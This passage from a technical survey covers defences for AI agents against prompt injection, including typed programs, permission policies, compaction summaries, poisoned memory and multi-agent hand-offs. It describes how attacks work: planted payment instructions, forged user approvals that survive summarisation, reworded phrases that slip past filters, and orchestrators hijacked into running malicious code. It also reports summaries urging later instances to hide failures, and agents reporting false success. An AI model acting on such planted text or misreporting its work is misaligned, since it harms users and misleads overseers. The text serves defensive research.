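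The agent can't build a `Trusted Bib` itself, because the library hides the means of making one. It also can't use Haskell's ordinary file-writing function, because that function's type permits any input or output and the agent's program must have the narrower type `BibIO`. The agent can still sort, filter and compare entries freely. In a test on 100 topics with Claude Sonnet 5, an ordinary agent with web search got the authors, year or identifier wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations, while Elba made no such errors in 925. The types guarantee where an entry came from, but not its relevance to the topic.

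The second policy controls access to files. A program receives a `Path`, a token that grants access to one folder, and may narrow it to a subfolder or file. A program that instead passes a plain string, such as a password file's location, fails the type check. A symbolic link, which redirects one location to another, could still lead outside the folder, so the library resolves links at run time and refuses any that do.

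The third policy tracks information flow with LIO, an existing Haskell library that keeps one label for the whole computation, as FIDES does for its context. LIO checks the label entirely at run time, so a well-typed program can still fail halfway, as can also happen in LLMbda.

Unlike Meijer's planner, an Elba agent may read data and then decide what to do next. Its program can call the agent again with what it has found, and the new program must pass the same type check. The calling program can give the new call a stricter type but not a looser one. Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the type system enforces for ordinary programs also holds for programs that call agents, as long as every generated program passes the check. Code that fails the check never runs, so the guarantee doesn't depend on what the model writes. The proof replaces each agent call with equivalent ordinary code,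 starting with calls that can make no further calls and then working up to their callers.

### What the policies cost

Zhou and colleagues tested the information-flow policy on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with four models. Without attacks, Elba completed 64 of 84 runs across the four models with its policy off and 37 with it on. CaMeL completed 61 with its policies off and 20 with them on. The types themselves caused few retries, an average of 0.13 per run, and only 7 of 2,688 runs exceeded the retry limit. Elba took about three times as long as CaMeL, mainly because it calls a model again after reading data.

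Elba used a low-water-mark policy like Biba's, while CaMeL used its own rules, so Elba's advantage over CaMeL could come from the programming model, the policy or both.

AgentDojo's ordinary attacks all failed against both systems, even with policies off, so Zhou and colleagues could not use them to measure what the policies prevent. They instead simulated a model that always follows planted instructions. Whenever an agent received data containing such an instruction, the harness removed the real task and left only the attacker's text. The table gives the results for Elba as percentages, based on 735 runs per model and setting.

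| Model | Attacks stopped, policy off | Attacks stopped, policy on | Tasks completed, policy off | Tasks completed, policy on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.8 | 100 | 71.2 | 47.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.6 | 100 | 75.8 | 42.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.5 | 100 | 75.9 | 46.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.5 | 100 | 67.2 | 40.0 |

AgentDojo's program counted 29 visits to a fixed web address as successful attacks, but Zhou and colleagues reviewed them by hand and found them harmless. This test is stronger than a collection of fixed attack texts because the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the planted text is, though it covers only five attackers' goals. The policy stopped all five but reduced the share of tasks completed by 23 to 33 percentage points.

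### Fixing authority without checking a program

A system can also fix an agent's permissions before the agent reads anything, without requiring it to write a plan. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, which does this for coding agents. A model sees the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents, and predicts which files and commands the job will need. Ordinary code turns the prediction into a fixed upper limit on permissions. Each agent gets a share of the permissions within that limit, and the harness checks every call the agent makes against its share.

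In 300 runs on five small repair jobs, planted instructions took effect in 47 of 75 runs with no restrictions, in 33 of 75 under a policy written for the task but shared by all the agents, and in 3 of 75 with CapScope. Since the shared policy was also fixed in advance, most of the improvement came from dividing the permissions among the agents. An agent that only runs tests doesn't need permission to edit source code, and without that permission, planted text in the test output can't make it do so. With CapScope, the agents completed 68 repairs, as many as under the shared policy, but runs took an average of 316 seconds instead of 194.

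Bouras and colleagues briefly describe Bastion, which would combine fixed permissions with program checking. Omar, Ferris and Madhavapeddy (2024) proposed it in *Modularizing Reasoning about AI Capabilities via Abstract Dijkstra Monads*, an abstract for a workshop talk. Bastion would use policies written in F*, a language whose types can express logical properties. For each agent and task, the policy would select a set of permitted commands, and a verified type checker would reject any program that used others. A second AI could suggest further restrictions but could not expand the agent's access, because the policy would only subtract its suggestions from that access. The abstract reports no evaluation.

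### Who writes the specification

Every result above depends on someone stating the right rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) observes that companies usually write their requirements in ordinary language, and that existing systems often use a model to translate them into formal policies without validating the result. Some requirements cannot be translated at all because their meaning depends on the context, such as whether data is "sensitive".

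He et al. had a model draft Soteria's rules, then checked them by hand, clause by clause. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced between 24 and 41 formulas. While auditing the results, they still found wrongly encoded rules, which they corrected, and missing ones, which they added. Soteria's zero violations are therefore measured against the corrected formulas, and an undiscovered error in a formula would affect both the system and its score.

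Nikolaou and colleagues restrict the model to filling in templates such as "b only after a", which ordinary code turns into formulas. All the formulas were valid for all 97 AgentDojo tasks, whereas GPT-4.1 nano did so for only 12 when it wrote formulas directly. But valid formulas can still be wrong. The extracted requirements named exactly the right actions for 85 of the 97 tasks, and for only 12 of the 16 banking tasks.

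Like any policy, the permissions CapScope predicts can be too narrow or too wide. In two failed repairs, the model had left out permission to edit the source file. All three successful attacks came through a file of project instructions that the coding agent loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues explain that such attacks can succeed when an agent's share of the permissions is too wide, or when planted text influences which permissions the agent passes on.

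### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's tasks, which require an agent to change its plan after reading something. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) suggests that many tasks don't require this. It tests an agent called Baya, which writes a program before visiting a website. In 616 of 627 executions, no model read any of the site's content while the program ran. In the other 11, a model did, but the program had already fixed the available operations and their order. These figures count executions rather than completed tasks, so they don't show how often the programs succeeded.

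Even when an agent can write its plan in advance, the checker may lack the facts it needs. CaMeLoT could fully check 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo before execution. Most of the others depended on facts known only at run time, such as who can currently read a shared file. Meijer also expects some checks to remain at run time, as Java's checks on array accesses do.

For long-running agents, *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests rechecking the whole plan, or only the affected parts, after each change. Elba checks each new program as the agent writes it. Both approaches let the agent adapt, but they lose some of the advantage of checking the whole plan before any of it runs. If the agent cancels the flight in its first program and plans the new booking in its second, the checker may reject the booking after the cancellation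 has gone through.

### When a tool breaks its contract

A proof about a plan assumes that the tools do what their contracts specify. Soteria compares each result with the tool's postcondition and aborts the run if they don't match, because the proof no longer applies, but by then the tool has already acted. The comparison covers only what is in the postcondition, so a cancellation tool that returned the correct status but also sent the customer's details elsewhere would pass.

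A tool can also work correctly and still run hostile code. CapScope may let an agent run a project's tests, but the test program loads project code that an attacker may have changed. Bouras and colleagues therefore recommend also running the process in a sandbox.

Facts can also go out of date. *Agents as Software* (2026) gives the example of a calendar assistant that checks early in a conversation whether someone is free and acts on the answer later. A proof that the assistant always checks before booking would still be valid even if the person had accepted another meeting in between.

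The checker can also be wrong. Soteria relies on Dafny and the solver Z3, which are much larger than Lean's kernel. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) notes that automated testing with generated inputs has found dozens of bugs, most of them in Z3, that can make solvers give wrong answers. Its remedy is to have the solver produce a certificate for each answer and have separate, verified programs check it.

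## Progent and context compaction: permissions after a summary

An airline can check its cancellation rules by hand, as He and colleagues did for Soteria, but nobody can do that for every request a user might type. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the rules from the user's request, while ordinary code checks every tool call against them. Anyone who can change the text this model reads can therefore change the rules, and in a long session that text may be a summary the user never wrote.

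### Rules derived from a request

A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments, such as "allow a Slack message when the recipient is alice". Progent's code applies the forbidding rules first. It blocks any call that no rule covers, the default Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. After a refusal, the agent gets an error message with the reason and can try something else.

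Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The task on the list is to summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs permission to read mail and post messages. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy can narrow again to allow messages only to that name. But one of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the model that updates the policy could mistake this for part of the task.

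Progent handles the two kinds of update differently. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. When the model proposes a new policy P′, a solver checks whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

If an update only removes permissions, Progent applies it at once. Any other update counts as an expansion and needs approval. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. Even if planted text misleads the model, the agent gains no permission until someone approves it. The property doesn't guarantee that the first policy was right or that the approver will notice a bad request.

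On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the author of the rules, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little change in utility. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which has ten kinds of agent, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Every expansion was approved automatically in these tests, to imitate a careless user, so monotonic confinement had no effect and the 1.0% reflects how well the model wrote the rules. A policy fixed at the start of the task gave 2.5%, and having a person review every expansion reduced the rate to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few to check.

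Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. Progent can't stop harm from a call the task needs, and, like CaMeL, it doesn't protect against false text in an answer.

Narisetty and colleagues reran Progent in 2026 on a smaller scale, using the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B both as the agent and to write the rules. They used eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings and ran everything three times.

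| Condition | Attack success (%) | Utility under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.8 | 45.2 |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2 | 27.1 |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6 | 25.8 |

The adaptive attack presented the malicious action as a step the user had already authorised, in the hope that the model writing the rules would allow it. It was less successful than the standard attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the softer wording made the agent less likely to obey, so the weakness of the attack may explain the low figure as much as the defence does. In one of the three settings, the undefended agent resisted every attack, so that setting added nothing to the comparison. The loss of utility is much larger than in the original tests, perhaps because a small model writes poorer rules, and the protected agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Still, attacks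 on Progent succeeded at a low rate here, as they did under AutoDojo.

### The summary in the user's place

Progent's published integrations derive a policy once per session, which suits a benchmark with one task but not an assistant that receives one request after another. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) compared this with deriving a new policy for each request, in sessions with two tasks and no attack. The agent completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions when the policy was frozen at the first request, and in 41 of 60 when each request got a new policy. The failure that Fei and colleagues found occurred with per-request policies, which are a natural extension of Progent and not the version that Shi and colleagues tested.

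The system derives a policy from the latest user message, a position Fei and colleagues call the request slot. After compacting a conversation, many harnesses insert the summary as a user message. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions, 100 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 1,008 in OpenAI's Codex, and the summary took the request slot in every one. Eight other harnesses also put the summary there, according to their source code.

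Their main example is a banking agent whose user asks about spending in March.

| Event | Policy in force |
|---|---|
| The user asks how much they spent in March | No payments allowed |
| The agent reads a transaction that tells it to pay the attacker, and tries to | No payments allowed, so Progent blocks the transfer |
| The harness compacts the session, and the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work | No change yet |
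| The next request arrives, and Progent derives a policy from the summary | One transfer allowed, to the attacker's account |

No single component malfunctioned. A transfer had been blocked, the model wrote a narrow policy for its current task, and the code enforced that policy exactly. The mistake occurred when the compactor (the model that writes the summary) quoted a stranger's text and the harness attributed it to the user. Under Denning's combining rule, the summary would have been untrusted because the transaction was too, and no rule derived from it could have authorised a payment.

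In tests on 100 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task, 31 attacks succeeded after compaction with Progent and 33 with no defence. In a repeat of the Progent runs, 26 succeeded. GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries with instructions to preserve exact recipients and account numbers, so the conditions favoured the attacker.

The position of the summary mattered more than its contents. When the summary was in the request slot, 21 of 30 new policies allowed something the old ones hadn't, and 16 contained the attacker's account number. When Fei and colleagues inserted the same summaries as tool results, none of 28 policies changed.

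### How the account number gets through

A policy can contain the attacker's account number only if the summary does, since otherwise the model would have to guess it. Fei and colleagues put a bound on the guess. Suppose the policy has at most ℓ characters, and the account number is unpredictable enough that any one guess is right with probability at most 2^(−h). A text of ℓ characters contains at most ℓ² different stretches of text, so the policy includes the number with probability at most

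ℓ² · 2^(−h).

For a policy of 1,000 characters and an account number with 18 random digits, that probability is about one in a trillion. The measurements are consistent with this, since 918 of 1,472 summaries left out the attacker's identifier and none of the policies derived from those 918 contained it.

A compactor that drops account numbers doesn't solve the problem, however. Among 410 banking policies derived from summaries without the number, 78 still allowed the attacker's transfer because they didn't restrict the recipient. Fei and colleagues then ran the agent 80 times under such policies. In 26 runs, it reread the poisoned item, found the number again and completed the attacker's action.

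Warnings in the summary help more. When a summary contained a word such as "suspicious" or "untrusted", the policy included the attacker's identifier in 7 of 230 cases, compared with 349 of 536 cases when it contained no such word. To test whether the warning caused the difference, Fei and colleagues added one warning sentence to 150 summaries and changed nothing else. The number of policies that included the identifier fell from 92 to 58.

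Recent models add these warnings reliably when the planted text is a command. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 did so in 219 of 220 summaries that kept the identifier. In 19 of 20 live Claude Code sessions, the summary kept the attacker's account but recorded it as an instruction the agent had declined, and the policies left the account out.

Summaries rarely attach a warning to plain data. In one test, the user gives the agent the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The attacker wrote the notice, which gives a different account number and contains no instructions. After compaction, the user asks the agent to pay this month's rent. GPT-4o, working from summaries by the same two recent models, wrote policies that allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%). When GPT-5.5 wrote the policies, they allowed it in 59% of cases. Policies derived from the user's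 own messages never allowed that payment. Under the summary-derived policies, an agent running on GPT-5.4-mini paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

This is a worse failure than PIGuard missing the fraudulent bill, because the user had already stated the right account number and the system lost track of which information had come from them. In the PIGuard case, the user had relied on the document for the account number.

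### What text alone cannot reveal

Fei and colleagues proved that some of this is unavoidable for any system that judges text without knowing who wrote it. They call such a system a text-only pipeline, π. A compactor followed by a model that writes policies is one example. The theorem is

p_L(π) − p_A(π) ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

The symbols have these meanings:

- t is everything the pipeline reads, including one particular record, such as a bill, that carries an identifier id(t), such as an account number.
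- P_L is the probability distribution of t when a legitimate source wrote that record, and P_A is the distribution when the attacker wrote it.
- p_L(π) is the probability that the pipeline allows a sensitive call with id(t), such as a payment to that account, when t comes from P_L. p_A(π) is the same probability when t comes from P_A.
- TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

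The proof is short. Let g(t) be the probability that the pipeline allows the payment after reading t, taking account of any randomness in its models. Because the pipeline sees only the text, g(t) is the same whoever wrote the record. Therefore

p_L(π) − p_A(π) = Σ g(t) · [P_L(t) − P_A(t)],

where the sum runs over all possible texts. Since g(t) lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when g(t) is 1 for every text that is likelier under P_L and 0 for every other text. Its value is then exactly TV(P_L, P_A). A pipeline that followed this rule would reach the limit, so nobody can prove a tighter bound, but it would have to know both distributions.

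The same argument applies to a filter, with g(t) as the chance that the filter accepts the text. If the distance between genuine and forged bills is 0.1, a filter that accepts 95% of genuine bills must accept at least 85% of forged ones. If the attacker copies the format and the usual range of values perfectly, the distance is zero, and the filter accepts both equally often. A larger model or a better prompt can't change this. Ball and colleagues' theorem about filters requires an artificial model and a limit on the filter's computing time, whereas this result holds for any amount of computation.

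The theorem also explains why filters work better against commands than against plain data. A genuine bill almost never tells an AI assistant to send money somewhere, so the distributions of genuine bills and bills with injected commands are far apart. For plain data, the distance depends on how well the attacker imitates real documents, and the theorem doesn't determine it.

The bound limits only the gap between the two probabilities. A system can make both zero by refusing every account number that comes from a document, as a rule about trusted recipients does. To accept the genuine bill and refuse the forged one, the system needs evidence from outside the text, such as a signature from the supplier or a label recording where the number came from.

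### Carrying the user's own words across

Fei and colleagues propose letting the agent read the summary while giving the model that writes the policy only authenticated messages, word for word. These are the user's messages and, optionally, output from tools that the developer has designated as trusted. The proposal requires a property called request integrity, which means that after a compaction, the text used to derive the policy must be either the complete list of authenticated messages so far, unchanged and in order, or empty.

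A component they call the witnessed-request gate enforces this in three steps:

1. When a message arrives from the user, the harness attaches a message authentication code. This is a short tag computed with a secret key, which nobody can produce without the key. It covers the session, the message's number, its source and its exact bytes.
2. At compaction, a trusted program copies all the tagged messages verbatim and adds one more tag for the whole ordered list.
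3. Before a model writes the next policy, the gate checks every tag and compares the length of the list with the harness's own count of messages. If any check fails, the policy is empty and allows no calls.

The tag on each message exposes forgeries. The tag on the list exposes repeated or reordered messages, which would otherwise pass because their own tags are genuine. The count exposes missing messages, such as a later "cancel that payment".

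Fei and colleagues prove that, except with negligible probability, the policy writer receives exactly the authenticated messages or nothing. An attacker can therefore block the policy but can't influence what it contains. The proof assumes that the authentication code is unforgeable and the encoding is unambiguous. It also assumes that only the genuine input channel can issue tags, and that no trusted channel carries text an attacker can influence. Finally, it assumes that the agent can't reach the keys and counters, so they must be isolated from any agent that runs code. Text that a user pastes from elsewhere still counts as the user's.

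The table shows results for 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes after compaction. "Open to attack" counts the policies that would have allowed the attacker's call.

| Policy derived from | Agent reads | Open to attack | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | summary as a user message | 24 | 7 | 9 |
| Latest message only | summary as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Gate | summary as a user message | 5 | 0 | 13 |
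| Gate | summary as a tool result | 6 | 0 | 19 |
| Gate | the user's own messages | 2 | 1 | 26 |
| Request, with no compaction | full conversation | 8 | 2 | 27 |

No attack got through the gate when the agent read the summary, though with only 40 episodes the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%. One attack got through when the agent worked from the user's messages alone. The policies that remained open under the gate came from requests in which the user had not specified the recipient.

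Moving the summary into a tool result also stopped every attack in this test, and the agent completed almost as many tasks as with the gate. The gate has an advantage in the rent example. When the policy writer received only "pay this month's rent", it lacked the account the user had given earlier, and in every such session it did not restrict the recipient. With the gate, it still had the user's earlier message, and the code blocked all 34 of the agent's attempts to pay the attacker.

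The checks take 0.25 to 0.40 milliseconds per request and add a 32-byte tag to each message. Nobody has yet built the gate into a commercial harness. A harness that already keeps the user's messages in a store the agent can't write to doesn't need the tags.

OpenAI has done something similar in Codex. Since 15 October 2026, Guardian, the component that reviews Codex's riskier actions, has attributed compaction summaries to the assistant rather than the user. Fei and colleagues altered the summaries in saved sessions so that they listed a payment to the attacker as the user's pending request. Guardian approved the payment in 5 of 33 cases before the change and in none after it. Fei and colleagues also wrote their own filter on the same principle. Within a single process, it worked as well as the gate, but it accepted repeated and spliced messages that had passed through a file the agent could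 edit.

Neither form of authentication helps with a request like "pay the bill in this file". The user's message is genuine, but the account number comes from the supplier's document, and the text-only bound still applies to that document.

### Where the record of the speaker disappears

In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) traces a related failure to a line of harness code that runs before a model writes the summary. A harness normally stores each message with a separate field for the speaker's role, but some harnesses flatten the conversation into one string before compaction and mark the speakers only with labels in the text. Outside text can imitate those labels, and the summariser cannot tell a real user message from a fake one.

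The attack made outside text look like a user approval in 87% to 100% of summaries from the five harnesses that flatten conversations, and in none from the four that keep roles in separate fields. In a live test, one coding agent then ran the attacker's code about half the time, but never in matched runs without the planted approval. Most of the other tests used short, staged conversations. When the context window was full, as it is when agents compact in practice, the false approval still reached the summary, but the agent acted on it in only about 20% to 40% of runs.

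This resembles SQL injection more closely than most prompt injection does. The harness starts with a reliable boundary between speakers but discards it by pasting everything into one string, so a programmer can fix the fault by keeping the fields separate or neutralising imitation labels. For harnesses that still flatten the conversation, Dabirsiaghi tested a program that compares each statement the summary attributes to the user with the user's real messages. It caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly demoted 2% of the legitimate content. Instructing the summariser to beware of injections stopped only 13% to 25%.

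A system like Progent is still at risk even when the harness keeps roles separate during summarisation. Codex, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code are among the four harnesses with a rate of zero, but Fei and colleagues report that all three insert the finished summary as a user message. Even if the summary correctly records that an account number came from a file, a policy writer that treats the whole summary as the user's request can still authorise a payment to that account.

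### Prohibitions that disappear

A summary can also make an agent less safe by leaving out a rule. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gave seven models a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then a long run of ordinary work, and then a request that would break the rule. While the rule was in the context, no model broke it. After one compaction, the violation rate was 30% on average and 59% for the two worst models.

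Most of this happens because the summary drops the rule. Where a judge model checked the summaries, agents broke the rule in none of the 90 cases where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 cases where it didn't. The summariser also mattered more than the agent. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Chen set tight limits on summary length, which makes the problem worse. The violation rate was 7% with a 300-word limit and 28% with a 15-word limit.

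Violations rose most, by 50 percentage points, for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit or a required region for servers. They rose by only 6 points for rules against actions such as destroying a production database, which models often refuse to do anyway. A company's own rules often exist only in the context, so if the summary omits them, the model may have no other source for them.

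*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in longer and more realistic work. In one benchmark, agents rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. The first summary dropped about one of the three rules on average, and by the tenth compaction about two were missing. In records of real coding sessions, summaries were about six times as likely to drop instructions about how to work and what to leave alone as they were to drop descriptions of what to build. The models with large context windows scored about as well however often they compacted, because they could reread their files to recover the goal and their progress. A team that measured only utility would therefore not notice the missing rules.

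*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) warns that agents may then take actions the user explicitly forbade, such as disclosing information or skipping a required check, and proposes a separate step that extracts such constraints before the summariser runs. Chen proposes pinning, in which the harness withholds the rules from the summariser and reinserts them after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero in the main tests, although Chen also reports cases where simple pinning fails. Rules in the system prompt, which harnesses usually preserve, didn't decay either.

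Pinning only puts the rule back in the model's context, and the model still has to follow it. A reference monitor enforces its rules even if the summary drops them. Progent can enforce such rules through its generic policies, which stay fixed across all tasks and forbid actions that the policy derived from a request can't then allow. These policies suit restrictions on email domains or spending, but they can't enforce a request to keep the code's original style because there is no tool call to check.

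### Summaries that invent permissions

In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) measured how often summaries contain rules that nobody gave, even without an attacker. The tests used small open-weight models on made-up office and coding tasks, each with a ledger of the actions the agent was allowed to take. In fresh test runs, 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of another's contained a restriction that the ledger didn't support. False permissions were rarer, at 0.1% and 1.3% respectively.

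In some cases, someone had approved an action and then withdrawn the approval, but the summary mentioned only the approval. To test whether the false sentence caused harm, Chu restored the environment to its state at compaction and reran the agent with that sentence replaced by harmless filler. Unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. This comparison pooled two sets of runs after the fact, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs.

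The test that Chu had specified in advance found no significant effect from removing false restrictions. The original system prompt included the sentence "Some actions need approval." Replacing it with a statement that only actions named in the rules or the request need approval cut the share of summaries with false restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks. Agents asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before.

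Larger models have the problem too. Chu cites reports by OpenAI on models in training, including one that followed restrictions an earlier instance had invented in a summary. Other summaries contained instructions for the next instance to hide failures or invent missing data. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's compaction summaries and 0.27% of another's, and says that better grading during training has since lowered the rate. A filter that searches for text from outsiders would miss these instructions because the agent wrote them itself.

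### Memory that outlasts the session

Many agents also save notes for later sessions, so a false permission can do harm for longer. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) studies agents that update their notes as permissions change, and compares the notes with a hidden ledger. According to Chu, it found that agents recorded permissions nobody had given and later acted on them. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) counts forgotten statements separately from those that gained authority, so that a system can't appear safe merely because it remembers nothing. Chu reports that it found that storing the permitted uses alongside each memory sharply reduces unauthorised actions.

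An attacker can exploit the same weakness. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes an agent that reads a malicious web page and saves a note about it in its own words. Weeks later, the note looks like the agent's own knowledge. The paper also describes how a trusted tool can hide a text's untrusted origin by repeating it, and how several planted copies can make the text look like a consensus.

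The remedy is to record each item's source when it is written and never to raise its trust level because of how the text reads. An item from an outside source can't authorise any consequential action, and neither can a note or tool result derived from it. This extends Biba's rule over time, much as FIDES carries a label from an email to its summary. The two exceptions are when at least two independent trusted sources confirm the value, such as a company's supplier register and its bank, and when the user authorises one exact payment with a single-use token.

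Louck checked the design with TLC, a program that explores every state a formal model can reach. With three memory items and at most two sessions, no attack succeeded in any of the 3,270 reachable states. TLC did find an attack when the decision depended instead on an item's content or on an erasable record of its history. Another machine check showed that no single step can break the security property, but Louck argued by hand that this holds for any number of items and sessions. In tests on eight language models, disguised attacks succeeded up to 68% of the time against versions of earlier defences and never against this design.

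The guarantee assumes that the monitor correctly labels each item's origin when the item arrives. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, the tool's output gets the wrong label, which is why one trusted source isn't enough to confirm a value that came from outside. The formal model also ties each action to a single memory item. A real agent may read twenty notes before choosing a payee, and the monitor must identify which ones influenced the choice. If it misses a poisoned note, it will treat the payment as free of untrusted influence and allow it.

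## Hand-offs between agents: ChannelGuard, ControlValve and model routers

Context compaction passes a model's text to a later run of the same agent. In a multi-agent system, agents pass text to each other at every step, and an orchestrator reads it to decide which agent acts next. An outsider who can influence one agent's report may therefore influence which agents run after it.

### How one misled agent redirects the others

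An orchestrator is usually a language model, so it makes this choice by reading what the agents report. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) divides what agents send each other into data, such as file contents, and metadata, such as status reports and error messages. The orchestrator depends on the metadata. If a file reader reports that it couldn't open a spreadsheet, a useful orchestrator looks for another agent that can.

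But the file reader's report may repeat text from the file. If a stranger wrote that text to look like information about the task's progress, the orchestrator receives it from one of its own agents and can't reliably tell who wrote it. It may then call an agent with far more power than the file reader, such as one that runs code. The file reader only has to pass the text on for this to happen. Triedman and colleagues call such an agent a "confused deputy", the term David C applies to language models in general.

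They tested three open-source frameworks (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT) with OpenAI and Google models from 2024. When the user asked the system to look at a malicious web page, it ran the attacker's code in 45% to 64% of runs, depending on the framework and orchestrator. These are the paper's averages over the models. Simple averages of its per-model rates are higher, at about 49% to 77%, and one combination of model and orchestrator ran the code every time. Ordinary injections, which give instructions to a single agent, succeeded in at most 1% of runs.

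Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't prevent the hijacking. GPT-4o never complied when a user openly asked it to run malicious code, yet systems built on it ran such code in 58% to 90% of the web-page attacks. In several runs, an agent recognised the code as malicious but still reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered the code to be run.

A fixed order of agents didn't prevent the attack either. In one AutoGen configuration, the agents take turns in a set sequence, so no orchestrator chooses between them. The attack still succeeded in 58% of runs, and the agent that runs code got its turn whatever the user had asked for. A fixed order helps only if it leaves out agents that the task doesn't need.

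### ChannelGuard's six gates

*ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) puts a filter, called a gate, at the hand-offs between agents. In its pipeline, a planner divides a question among three workers, which can use a tool and a shared memory, and a final model combines their answers. The same gate checks the text at six points along this route.

The gate compares each sentence with a fixed list B of 20 attack phrases. A small model running locally converts a sentence s into a vector e(s), so that sentences with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures the similarity, with 1 for the same direction. The risk score of a text t is its closest match:

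risk(t) = max cos(e(s), e(b)), over all sentences s in t and all phrases b in B.

Scoring each sentence separately keeps an attacker from hiding one malicious sentence in a long harmless passage. The gate blocks a text that scores 0.60 or more. It cuts a text that scores between 0.42 and 0.60 to its first two sentences and passes anything lower unchanged.

Without a defence, the small open-weight models Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B followed 80% and 77% of malicious instructions placed in the user's request. ChannelGuard reduced these rates to 3% and 10%. The table shows what the gates contributed on the two models, with 30 runs per model for each attack.

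| Text the gate checks | Attack | Successes with no defence (Qwen, Llama) | Runs blocked by the gate (Qwen, Llama) | Successes with ChannelGuard (Qwen, Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | instructions in the request | 24, 23 | 26, 25 | 1, 3 |
| Tool result | instructions in the result | 2, 0 | 30, 30 | 0, 0 |
| Stored memory | instructions in the memory | 1, 0 | 30, 30 | 0, 0 |
| Worker's output | pushing all workers to one answer | 2, 2 | 30, 11 | 0, 2 |

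The other two gates check the planner's subtasks and the combined answers. The gate on subtasks blocked few texts, and the gate on combined answers blocked none at the standard threshold.

Almost all of the measured benefit came from the gate on the user's request. When Hossain and colleagues removed it, the success rates for attacks in the request rose to 73% and 77%. Removing any other single gate made no difference on these two models. They ran this comparison only for attacks in the user's request, so the other gates may still help against attacks that arrive later.

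However, there is little evidence of how much harm the later gates prevent. The gate on tool results blocked every tool attack on all five models, but only 2 of those 150 attacks had succeeded without any defence. The study counted an attack as successful if a harmless marker appeared in the final answer, whereas Triedman and colleagues measured whether the wrong agent ran the attacker's code. ChannelGuard's results therefore don't show whether it would stop an attacker from redirecting an orchestrator.

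Rewording the attack defeated the filter, a weakness of phrase lists that David C warned about. When an attacker who knew the phrase list expressed the same instruction in other words, the success rate on Qwen was 63% without ChannelGuard and 60% with it. ChannelGuard made no difference on Llama (57%) or GPT-5 (67%). A language model used as a classifier reduced the rate to zero on the two open models and to 43% on GPT-5, but it checked only the user's request.

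The study is more useful for showing which component stopped an attack. Without ChannelGuard, none of 90 tool and memory attacks succeeded against GPT-5 on Microsoft's Azure service, but Azure's own filter had stopped 54 of them. A company that moved to another provider would lose that filter, and it couldn't tell from the earlier attack success rate of zero that it had been relying on it. Hossain and colleagues call protection that an application doesn't control "borrowed safety".

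ChannelGuard didn't change accuracy on ordinary work, tested with 30 maths problems, and each gate takes about 5 milliseconds. The gates need no extra model calls, but the full pipeline has Claude Sonnet 4.5 score each surviving worker's answer five times, which is its most expensive stage.

*MAS-Guard* (2026) combines several specialised checks at the boundaries between users, agents and tools. It reduces attack success by 71.5% to 86.3%, so 13.7% to 28.5% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed still do.

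### ControlValve and a graph of permitted calls

*Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jha et al., 2025) presents ControlValve, which restricts calls between agents by enforcing a fixed graph of permitted calls and a rule for each one. A message may still lead the orchestrator to attempt a call to the wrong agent, but ControlValve blocks the call if it isn't in the graph.

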